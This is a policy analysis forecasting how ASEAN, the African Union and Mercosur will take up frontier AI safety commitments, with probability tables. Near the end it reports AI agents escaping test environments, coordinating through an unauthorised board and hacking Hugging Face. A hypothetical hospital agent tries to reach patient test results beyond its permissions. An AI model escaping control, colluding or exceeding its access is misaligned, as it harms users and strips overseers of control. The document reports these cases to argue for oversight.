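The Bletchley Declaration commits its signers to very little. Governments recognised that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, and resolved to study the risks together and write policies based on them. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) allows those policies to differ according to national circumstances and sets no deadline. The European Union is the only bloc among the signers. Under a note in the text, "countries" can include international organisations acting within their legislative or executive powers. The EU has such powers over AI, but ASEAN has none, so an ASEAN signature would have added little to those of its members.

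Bletchley did lead each of the seven signers from the three blocs to nominate someone to the panel that advises on the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence on AI risks. Rwanda and the Philippines would probably not have sent anyone to comment on such a report if the summit had not commissioned it. The duty is small, but officials in those countries now have a colleague who has read the evidence closely.

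The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) was more specific. In it, ministers named two severe risks, help with chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. They also recognised that governments have a role in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models developed in their own countries, which has no practical effect in Indonesia or Nigeria because nobody develops such models there. The second role they recognised was setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models available in their countries. This applies to all six signers from the blocs, since anyone in Jakarta or Lagos can use the leading models. None of the six is known to have passed a law specifically on frontier models.

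The Seoul statement's signers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the level of risk that would be unacceptable without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described this as a commitment by 27 governments and the EU to develop shared thresholds. The Paris summit ended without governments agreeing on any. The six bloc members are no more to blame for this than the United States or Britain, which had far more expertise to contribute.

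Brazil signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul ministerial statement. This is weak evidence of a change of policy, because Brazil signed the broader Paris statement the following year.

### The broader declarations from Paris and New Delhi

More members signed once the summits moved away from severe risks. Thirteen states from the three blocs endorsed the Paris statement of February 2025, compared with six in Seoul. The Paris statement deals mostly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration, and covers safety only briefly. The United States and Britain did not sign, and Britain's objection was partly that the text contained too little about national security. The list of Paris signers therefore does not reliably show which governments worry about dangerous models.

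The AU Commission's signature in Paris is the closest any of the three blocs has come to joining as a bloc. But it did not commit the 48 member states that had not signed individually. Member governments would have had to approve the text for it to become AU policy, for example through their heads of state or foreign ministers.

By the end of the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, 88 countries and organisations had endorsed its declaration, and others joined within days. The declaration is voluntary and is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI more widely. It includes a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for making AI trustworthy, which regulators without a laboratory could use. It does not require signers to test models or report incidents.

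A government could sign both summit declarations without changing anything it did, which probably explains much of their popularity. The subject matter also helped, because access to computing power and language data is a more pressing problem for Senegal than a model that escapes its developer's control.

### Singapore and Kenya in the testing network

The network of AI safety institutes is the best evidence that members did something they would not otherwise have done. In Seoul in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU announced that they intended to cooperate on AI safety science. Singapore was the only country from the three blocs among them, according to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Kenya was also a founding member by the time the network first met, in San Francisco that November.

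Members have run joint tests, with Singapore in a leading role. In one exercise, published in 2025, they gave language models the same kinds of harmful requests in ten languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, and speakers of each language checked the answers. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. Kenya contributed knowledge that the developers' staff were unlikely to have, without needing to train a model or own a large data centre.

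Singapore would have paid for AI safety research without the network. It created its institute by giving an existing university research centre a new role. But the joint tests depended on the network, because they needed partners and a common method, which also makes it possible to compare the results for Malay with those for English.

The network cannot force developers to provide access, and it does not approve models for sale. In December 2025 it renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that describes its work more accurately.

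### The September call and the Paris Call

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Norway and Finland launched an appeal for stronger oversight of frontier AI. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. They include Lawrence Wong of Singapore, William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa. No Mercosur leader signed at the launch. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026), whose count is slightly higher, notes that the United States and China were missing.

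The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the leaders had urged binding safety measures. The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access, but they promised no laws of their own. They also asked governments and "regional organisations" to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation. Some members of ASEAN and the AU have therefore invited both organisations to do what the ASEAN AI Safety Network and the AU's strategy have so far described only in general terms.

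The Paris Call of 9 November goes into more detail, and its list of signers depends on the date of the source. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries, none from the three blocs, and describes the statement as open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, names nine, adding Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone. The wording also varies slightly, as the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that need urgent results, while the Canadian version does not.

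Sierra Leone has accepted more on paper than any other member of the three blocs. Governments that signed the Paris Call undertook to:

- help build a common framework for evaluating frontier models;
- publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format;
- share timely information about serious cyber and loss-of-control incidents;
- offer whistleblowers a secure and confidential way to raise concerns.

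They also recognised that their laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

Some of this is easy for Sierra Leone because it has no frontier laboratory whose employees might need protection, and probably no evaluations to publish. Responsibility for damage could matter more. If an AI agent sold by a foreign company emptied accounts at a bank in Freetown, customers would need to know whether they could sue the bank, the software supplier or the developer. President Julius Maada Bio has called for stronger cooperation on frontier AI security and a greater African voice in governing it, according to his office's *Sierra Leone's President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Stronger Global Cooperation*. Sierra Leone signed less than a month ago, so it is too soon to expect a law.

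Singapore and Kenya are each named in five of the table's seven rows, so their absence from both lists is odd. Organisers assembled the Paris Call quickly, and both governments could still join. Its duties are also more concrete than those in the September call, so a careful government might want its lawyers to read them first.

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call was too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, points out that it contains no shared risk limits, which the Seoul ministers had hoped to propose by February 2025. Google, Meta, China and the United States had not signed.

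### Wong's pilot for reporting AI incidents

Norway and Finland held an online meeting on 28 October 2026 to follow up the September call, and Wong used it to propose an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. The European Commission and 22 countries took part in the meeting, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

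His model was civil aviation, in which investigators study near misses as well as crashes and share the lessons with other countries. The purpose of an investigation is to prevent another accident, and courts deal with blame separately. Under international rules, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the country where the plane was designed has a right to take part. A state that builds no aircraft therefore has a formal role in aviation safety. This is part of the appeal for Singapore, which uses frontier AI heavily but develops none.

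Wong argued that most of what is known about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although businesses and governments that use the models also come across serious failures. Suppose a hospital in Manila uses an AI agent to book appointments, and the agent tries to open patients' test results but is stopped by a permission setting. Nobody has been harmed and no data has leaked, so the hospital may have no legal duty to report the attempt, even though a hospital in Nairobi that is about to install the same agent would want to know about it.

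The pilot would cover cases like this one. Participants would first agree on incident categories and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. Wong wanted to learn what worked before anyone considered a wider framework. He also suggested that small groups of interested countries from different regions lead particular pieces of work and build on existing efforts. Such a group would not need the consent of all eleven ASEAN members.

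Aviation is an imperfect guide, however. Aircraft carry flight recorders, and investigators can examine the wreckage. The Manila hospital would have its own records of what the agent did, but the developer would hold most of the information about why it did it. Staff might also mistake a badly configured permission for a fault in the model. Airlines report near misses partly because regulators license them and have spent decades reassuring pilots that an honest report will not end their careers. A hospital that admitted a failure to an international pilot programme would risk its reputation to help strangers.

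It is unclear who supports the proposal. AsiaOne's report names no government or company that had agreed to take part. Every signer of the September call, including Kenya and South Africa, has endorsed shared reporting of serious incidents in principle. Twelve days after Wong spoke, the Paris Call's signers went a little further and saw value in aligning how they classify incidents, but they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Singapore started ASEAN's response team by paying for it, and a pilot with three or four countries would cost less.

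### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to every UN member state. That includes all 71 members of the three blocs except the Sahrawi Republic, which belongs to the AU but not to the UN. The Dialogue was for discussion, and its co-chairs were to summarise the views they heard rather than negotiate a treaty. A UN preview, republished as allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* (2026), quotes the co-chairs, from Estonia and El Salvador, but no government from the three blocs. Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, said developing countries were particularly worried that AI would leave them too far behind to catch up. The preview also quotes Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asking whether member states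 would act. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so she was not speaking for the Philippines.

The panel's preliminary report gave these governments a stronger argument for a role in safety. allAfrica's *AI Explained* (2026) summarises its finding that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Many developing countries depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit, and the systems' developers do many of the safety assessments themselves. Fear of being left behind and fear of unsafe models therefore lead to some of the same demands, such as trained evaluators and access to models. But the two fears conflict in other respects, since a government that wants the newest model as soon as possible may be reluctant to support a rule that delays its release.

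On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. None of the three blocs is known to have responded jointly by early December. Mercosur had the clearest opportunity, because its presidents met eleven days after the call, but the only AI commitment reported from their summit concerned education. The lack of a response from ASEAN and the AU means very little, because ASEAN's leaders had held their summit before Guterres spoke and the AU Assembly does not normally meet until February.

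In the September call, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa had already asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. That is close to what Guterres wants, although exploring an institution is much easier than paying for one or letting its inspectors in.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, announced plans for a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. The plan emphasises sharing AI's benefits and helping poorer countries build their own capacity, which fits the AU strategy's priorities better than a text on biological weapons does. It is uncertain which of the 71 states have joined. Governments often welcome a partner's initiative in a joint statement without accepting membership, so the evidence of joining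 would be a signature on the organisation's founding agreement. A state that joins could also support the UN framework or the Paris Call.

### Promises between companies and their home governments

Frontier AI companies have made their most specific safety promises without the blocs' member states. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish how they would assess severe risks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, but none had its headquarters in the three blocs.

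The UK government announced that the companies would take input from governments and AI safety institutes when setting their thresholds. The commitments themselves mention the companies' "home governments", and only as appropriate. They also list those governments among the trusted parties that may receive details too sensitive to publish. OpenAI's home government is the United States, so Indonesia has no claim to be consulted, however many Indonesians use ChatGPT. Singapore is in a somewhat better position because it has a safety institute, but the companies did not promise to accept its advice.

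The White House accord of September 2026 is narrower still. Companies signed its voluntary commitments with President Trump, but no other governments did. In December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord gives other governments no part in writing the standards or choosing the auditors. If an auditor found a weakness in a model that Malaysian banks relied on, the accord would give Malaysia's regulator no right to see the report.

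These states can still benefit, because a safeguard that a company adds to a model in California usually protects users in Lagos too, and anyone can read the safety frameworks that companies publish. But a company that weakens its safeguards breaks no promise to Nigeria, and Nigeria has no agreed procedure for objecting.

Signers of the Paris Call, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, committed to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". A regulator in Sierra Leone could therefore recognise another country's standards instead of writing its own. It would still need the legal power to do so, and someone on its staff who could tell whether a developer had met the standards.

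## How to forecast each bloc's response

By the end of 2028, ASEAN and the African Union will probably each have issued a statement on the severe risks of frontier AI, and ASEAN will probably have endorsed some way of sharing reports of AI incidents. It is very unlikely that most members of any bloc will have written a frontier AI safety commitment into national law by then. A penalty or order against a company is somewhat more likely, because one determined government could impose it alone.

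The probabilities in the table are the author's judgement. Each cell gives the chance of endorsement, then of national law in most members, then of enforcement. Declarations have only the first figure because they create no duty.

| Commitment | ASEAN | African Union | Mercosur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | 85% | 75% | 40% |
| Sharing incident reports | 65% / 3% / 15% | 35% / under 1% / 3% | 15% / 2% / 5% |
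| Testing models | 55% / 2% / 5% | 30% / under 1% / 2% | 10% / 1% / 3% |
| Conditions on sale or use | 20% / 3% / 15% | 25% / under 1% / 5% | 10% / 2% / 5% |
| Binding limits on development | 5% / under 1% / under 1% | 10% / under 1% / under 1% | 3% / under 1% / under 1% |

Endorsement means that ministers or leaders adopt a new joint text that makes the promise and covers the most capable general-purpose models. "Most members" means six states in ASEAN, 28 in the African Union and three in Mercosur. Enforcement means that an authority in any member publicly penalises a company, or orders it to act, for breaking a duty of that kind, even if the duty exists only in national law. The scoring table uses a stricter test, which requires a penalty under a regional rule, and lists no such penalty. Using that test here would put nearly every figure close to zero.

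### Turning past cases into probabilities

A forecast starts with the closest past cases and the share of them that succeeded. With so few cases, the raw share can mislead, since two failures in two attempts do not prove that a third would fail. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If *s* of *n* cases succeeded, the estimate is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2), which gives 25% rather than zero after two failures. The forecaster then adjusts the estimate for whatever is different this time, which is the least precise step.

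Data protection is the best guide to how fast national laws spread within a bloc. In ASEAN, the sixth national data protection law came 15 years after the first, which passed in 2010. In Mercosur, the third came 18 years after Argentina's, and the African Union took about 20 years to reach 28. No bloc had laws in most of its member states within three years of the first. For comprehensive AI laws in ASEAN, that three-year mark falls at the end of 2028, counting from Viet Nam's law, the bloc's first.

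The formula gives 20% for zero out of three, but that is too high because none of the blocs came close. Three years after Malaysia passed its data protection law, three of ten ASEAN members had such a law. AI laws could follow a similar path. *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026) reports that Malaysia's government plans to introduce an AI bill in early 2027 and that two Indonesian presidential regulations were awaiting signature in September. Even if all of these took effect and covered general-purpose models, ASEAN would have only three of the six countries it needs.

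### Declarations

All three blocs readily issue statements on subjects they choose. Mercosur's presidents condemned American spying within days of the first newspaper report, and the AU settled its position on cyberspace law in about fifteen months. But the blocs rarely sign statements written by others. Each bloc could have signed six worldwide AI declarations since 2023, and the only known signature is the AU Commission's in Paris.

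The forecast covers statements issued by the bloc itself, and one sentence on AI-assisted cyberattacks in a summit communiqué would count. Singapore has strong reasons to propose such a statement when it chairs ASEAN in 2027. The AU's Peace and Security Council has already asked for a common position on AI. The probability is lower for Mercosur because Argentina's government is courting AI companies and can block any text.

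### An ASEAN incident scheme, worked through

Suppose Singapore brings Lawrence Wong's reporting pilot to ASEAN and proposes that national response teams exchange AI incident reports through the regional CERT's existing channel. The closest past cases are the CERT itself and ASEAN's adoption of the UN cyber norms. ASEAN endorsed both, so the formula gives a 75% chance of endorsement. The CERT opened after four years of talks, and officials took six years to finish the checklist for the norms. Neither was working within 25 months, which is about the time left until the end of 2028, so the formula gives a 25% chance of a working scheme by then.

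A second estimate divides the path into steps and multiplies them.

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps happen | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| A member formally proposes the scheme by the end of 2027 | 80% | 80% |
| Ministers endorse it by the end of 2028 | 80% | 64% |
| At least six national teams can use it by then | 45% | 29% |
| A member is known to have reported a serious incident of its own | 30% | 9% |

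The first figure is high because Singapore wants such a scheme. Tan Kiat How, one of its ministers, said in September that countries could find common ground on evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). It is not higher because Wong, as quoted by AsiaOne, prefers small groups of interested countries from several regions, and Singapore might decide that ASEAN is too slow. The third figure would be lower if the teams had to build a new channel. The last figure reflects how seldom governments publicise their own failures, and outsiders could not distinguish a scheme that worked well in private from one that nobody used.

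The two methods nearly agree, but this is weak evidence that they are right because the same person chose all the numbers. The chance of a working scheme would be 45% if each of the first three steps were ten percentage points more likely, and 17% if each were ten points less likely. The author's forecast is 65% for endorsement and 30% for a working scheme.

Most of ASEAN's 15% for enforcement comes from Viet Nam, which already has a legal duty to report incidents and could penalise a company once the grace periods end in 2027. The AU has no response team, and its digital trade protocol only asks governments to try to cooperate on incidents, though a common position could still recommend sharing reports. Mercosur's information security body has produced no visible common policy since 2014. Brazil's AI bill would create a duty to report, but companies normally get time to comply with a new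 law, so a penalty before 2029 would be quick.

### Testing, sale and limits on development

ASEAN's mutual recognition arrangement for telecommunications equipment is the closest precedent for shared AI testing, and Mercosur failed to produce a similar arrangement. One success in two cases gives a starting estimate of 50% that a bloc will agree to shared testing. The estimate for ASEAN should be slightly higher because Singapore already runs tests and could offer them to its neighbours. The estimate for the AU should be lower because Kenya is the only AU member in the international testing network. A law requiring developers to submit test results would also require officials who could interpret them.

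Conditions on sale or use will be harder for a bloc to endorse because governments would have to refuse products that their citizens want. However, a national regulator can act alone under existing law. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexual images of real women and children. They restored access within weeks, when xAI promised safeguards. In 2024 Brazil's data protection authority stopped Meta for about two months from training AI on Brazilians' posts.

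In both cases the harm was easy to see. But a regulator who blocked a model over a worrying test result about biological weapons could point to no victims, and would have to explain the decision to every business that lost the service. This is why the enforcement figures are no higher than 15%.

The blocs' technology record contains nothing close to a limit on development, but their members have promised not to build nuclear weapons, which most of them did not have. In December 1995, ten Southeast Asian states signed a treaty against nuclear weapons in their region, and it took effect 15 months later. The African equivalent opened for signature in April 1996 and took effect in July 2009. Latin American governments opened a similar treaty in 1967, but it did not fully bind Argentina and Brazil, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes, until 1994.

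These treaties suggest that a state can give up a technology it lacks, and that the states with the most to lose join last. Negotiations on an AI limit would start with less already agreed. Everyone knew what a nuclear weapon was, and most of the signers had already renounced it under a worldwide treaty, whereas governments have no agreed definition of a dangerous AI model and no draft to sign. ASEAN discussed its nuclear treaty for about a decade before anyone signed it. That was comparatively quick, and an AI limit negotiated at the same pace would not be ready within the next two years.

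### Why governments might refuse

Two days before Viet Nam's AI law took effect, an American trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked for an 18-month moratorium, Kashyap reports. Viet Nam went ahead with the law, although its grace periods gave existing systems much of that time anyway. The association did not threaten that its members would leave, but a smaller country that wants the newest models may agree to a delay even without such a threat.

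Governments make a related argument about development. In June 2026 Indonesia urged ASEAN to build a joint framework for governing AI and warned that unequal access to the technology could deepen the region's existing gaps (Awani, *Indonesia gesa ASEAN bangunkan rangka kerja tadbir urus AI bersama*, 2026). Indonesia could therefore support common rules but object to one that delayed a model's release. Singapore, whose main priority as chair is getting more small businesses to use AI, could object for similar reasons.

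Some Africans distrust rules written elsewhere. TechCabal's *Why Africa cannot afford to import its AI governance frameworks* (2026) argues against adopting them, but it is a sponsored article, so it is evidence that the argument has an audience rather than that any government holds it. The objection is fair when an imported rule assumes a regulator with hundreds of staff. It is less persuasive for severe risks, because a model that helps someone attack a bank is dangerous in Accra for much the same reasons as in Paris.

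Dependence on the United States and China may matter more than any of these. *ASEAN must navigate US-China AI rivalry* (Aqil, 2026) describes Southeast Asia as caught between Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, and the organisation that China has proposed. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, telling the Security Council that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Given this opposition, a government that needs American chips will think carefully before sponsoring a binding text.

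### Why they might agree

The main argument for adoption is that these countries are exposed to harm from systems they do not control. The United States and China made a narrow agreement on AI incidents in September 2026. Phar and Li (2026) argue in *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* that a hotline between the two will manage their own crises but will not protect Southeast Asia from the collateral damage. The agreement could still help Indonesia if it prevented an accident, but Indonesia would have no right to a warning.

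African writers put more weight on skills. Abubakari Saddiq Adams, a cybersecurity consultant, argues in CircleID's *Africa Is Adopting AI but Who Is Governing the Risks?* that institutions may lack the capacity to govern systems they did not design, and that a national strategy does not decide who approves a system or answers for its failures. Paulette Watson, in The Business & Financial Times' *Who will decide whether AI is safe for Africa?* (2026), wants African governments and businesses to be able to evaluate AI themselves. Both arguments support a testing commitment more than a ban, but acting on either would cost money the AU does not have.

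A government has a reason to promise to ban something nobody in its country is doing, because it gives up little. Ministers seldom say this openly, perhaps because it makes the promise sound empty.

Outside funding could help with the commitments that cost money. EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026) reports that Japan announced its AI safety partnership with ASEAN at a summit that also adopted a statement on energy and critical minerals. The offer was therefore part of a wider relationship that ASEAN governments value. The earlier cases suggest that funding can pay for a new office but does much less to get laws passed.

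### Data centres and the American chip rule

Malaysia seems to have the most leverage of any ASEAN member. It has 117 data centres, and data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, about US$30 billion, according to Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. Its government controls the land, electricity and permits that the operators need. But the investment figures also show how much Malaysia would lose if the operators went elsewhere.

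The events of November 2026 showed that the United States had more leverage than Malaysia. American officials suspected the Singapore company Megaspeed of helping Chinese customers get around limits on advanced Nvidia chips, which the company denied. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that on 12 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he could not see what law he would use to investigate Megaspeed's Malaysian unit if it had bought the chips for its own data centres. A week later Malaysia was investigating it. After Washington put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist on 24 November, Malaysia told data centre operators not to host or serve any of them.

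A new American rule came in between, and has been in force since 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two relevant requirements. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is American-owned. Suppliers anywhere also need one if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a tiny fraction of what developers use to train a frontier model. Data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

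The rule is about China and contains no general safety test for AI models. The US Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid existing restrictions. Yet it reached four ASEAN members and Brazil at once, without their consent. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing. Johari responded that operators should comply and that Malaysia would ask Washington to explain the details (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)).

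Investors reacted before the rule appeared. Bankers said about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). An unnamed former project manager told Mustaffa that up to half of the region's signed future capacity might never be built. Both figures are guesses from anonymous people in a worried industry, but a finance minister would take them seriously.

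If the United States attached safety conditions to its chip licences, those conditions could spread through Southeast Asia faster than any ASEAN treaty. The host governments would have little say in them, and a later American president could remove them.

Malaysia could still gain some leverage of its own. It is considering a law to monitor data centres, and wants applicants to disclose who will operate a site, where it is and how many AI chips they will bring in. The government's aim is to prevent smuggling, but it may also build part of a safety system, because an inspector would need the same information before checking a limit on AI training.

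A host country that alone sets stricter requirements may lose investment to a neighbour. If Malaysia required developers to report large training runs and Thailand did not, the next data centre might go to Thailand. A common ASEAN rule would remove that reason to choose Thailand, but each member would gain by quietly ignoring the rule, which makes this a collaboration problem, like roaming charges.

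### Buyers and market access

Hospitals, banks and ministries have simpler leverage because they sign the contracts. Kashyap recommends that they require notice before a supplier changes a model, a deadline for reporting incidents, cooperation with inspections and the right to suspend use. If the supplier refuses to disclose its tests, the buyer should do more of its own testing, use the system for fewer tasks or not rely on it.

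Singapore's banking regulator shows how this can work without an AI law. It reviewed how selected banks managed AI in 2024 and published the practices it expected. Kashyap notes that it cannot fine a bank for departing from these practices, but it can check for them during inspections and examine careless banks more closely. Banks then have a reason to demand information from developers the regulator could not easily reach, such as one in California. Indonesia's banking regulator has also issued guidance.

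A bloc could help by writing one set of contract terms for its member governments to use when buying AI. ASEAN has already written model clauses for personal data, and common terms for AI would be an easy next step. The African trade protocol would not prevent such terms, since it excludes government purchasing. Their reach would be limited, because a ministry's contract does not cover people who use a free chatbot at home.

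A country's size also matters when its government threatens to shut a company out, as Nigeria's dispute with Meta showed. Indonesia's size gave it similar leverage over Grok's developer. Small countries would do better to buy jointly or copy terms a larger neighbour has already obtained.

### Whether frontier AI is too different

The main objection to this method is that frontier AI moves too fast and is too dangerous for the blocs' record on set-top boxes and data protection laws to be any guide. The events of 2026 make this a serious objection. In July a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. AI has also received more diplomatic attention than any television standard did. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the Security Council held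 its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI in September, and that 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier.

However, urgency has rarely made ratification quick. Smoke from Indonesian fires covered much of Southeast Asia in 1997, but Indonesia didn't ratify ASEAN's treaty on the problem until 17 years later. The AU adopted a treaty for an African Medicines Agency in February 2019, a year before the pandemic reached the continent, and it took effect 33 months later, in November 2021. The Malabo Convention took three times as long, and the pandemic may have sped up the medicines treaty, but 33 months is still more than the 25 that remain here.

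The best counterexample also concerns accident reporting. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in April 1986, governments negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents by September, and it took effect in October. It needed only three states to take effect, and an international agency was ready to run it. Even so, Brazil ratified it only in 1990 and Indonesia only in 1993.

Danger therefore seems to speed up statements and simple reporting systems more than national laws. Malaysia's conduct in November suggests that a threat to investment can also get a government to act within days, provided a minister can act without parliament. If an AI system caused mass deaths in a member state, I would raise the chance that ASEAN endorses incident sharing from 65% to about 90%, but the chance that most members have reporting laws only from 3% to perhaps 10%.

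The objection is right that slow procedures will do more harm with AI. A television standard was still useful when it arrived late, but a rule that takes nine years to become binding will describe models that nobody uses any more. That is a reason to choose faster instruments, such as purchasing terms or a pilot among a few countries, but it won't speed up the slow ones.

### Common mistakes

Forecasters can easily mistake signatures for compliance. A forecaster who saw only the Hanoi signing ceremony for the UN cybercrime convention would have expected it to produce far more law than it has.

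A missing signature doesn't show that a government rejected a commitment, since many governments were never invited to the AI summits. Forecasters can also easily credit a bloc with laws its members would have passed anyway. Viet Nam's AI law is weak evidence of ASEAN's influence, as a Brazilian one would be of Mercosur's.

Forecasters can also err by treating a bloc as a single actor. A 15% forecast of enforcement in ASEAN depends mostly on Viet Nam and somewhat on Malaysia, so news from Laos should hardly change it.

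### Signs that should change the forecasts

These signs are public, and most should be visible by the end of 2027. The new figures are again the author's judgement.

| Sign | Forecast to change |
|---|---|
| ASEAN's digital ministers take up a specific AI incident scheme | Working scheme: 30% to 45% |
| No member has proposed one by the end of 2027 | Working scheme: 30% to 5% |
| The AU Assembly orders a common position on AI in February 2027 | AU declaration: 75% to 90% |
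| Viet Nam publicly investigates a company for failing to report an incident | ASEAN enforcement on incidents: 15% to 40% |
| Brazil's Chamber of Deputies passes the AI bill with a short compliance period | Mercosur enforcement on incidents: 5% to 15% |
| Malaysia passes a data centre law that covers what operators train or run | ASEAN enforcement of conditions on use: 15% to 25% |
| A developer withdraws a model from a member state to avoid a safety rule | Endorsement of conditions on sale, all blocs: cut by half |

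The date of the AU's decision matters as much as the decision itself, because drafting takes time. If the AU moves as fast as it did on its cyberspace position, a request in February 2027 could lead to a text in time, but one made in 2028 probably could not. In Southeast Asia, a published budget and staff list for the AI Safety Network's secretariat in Kuala Lumpur would be more informative than another declaration.
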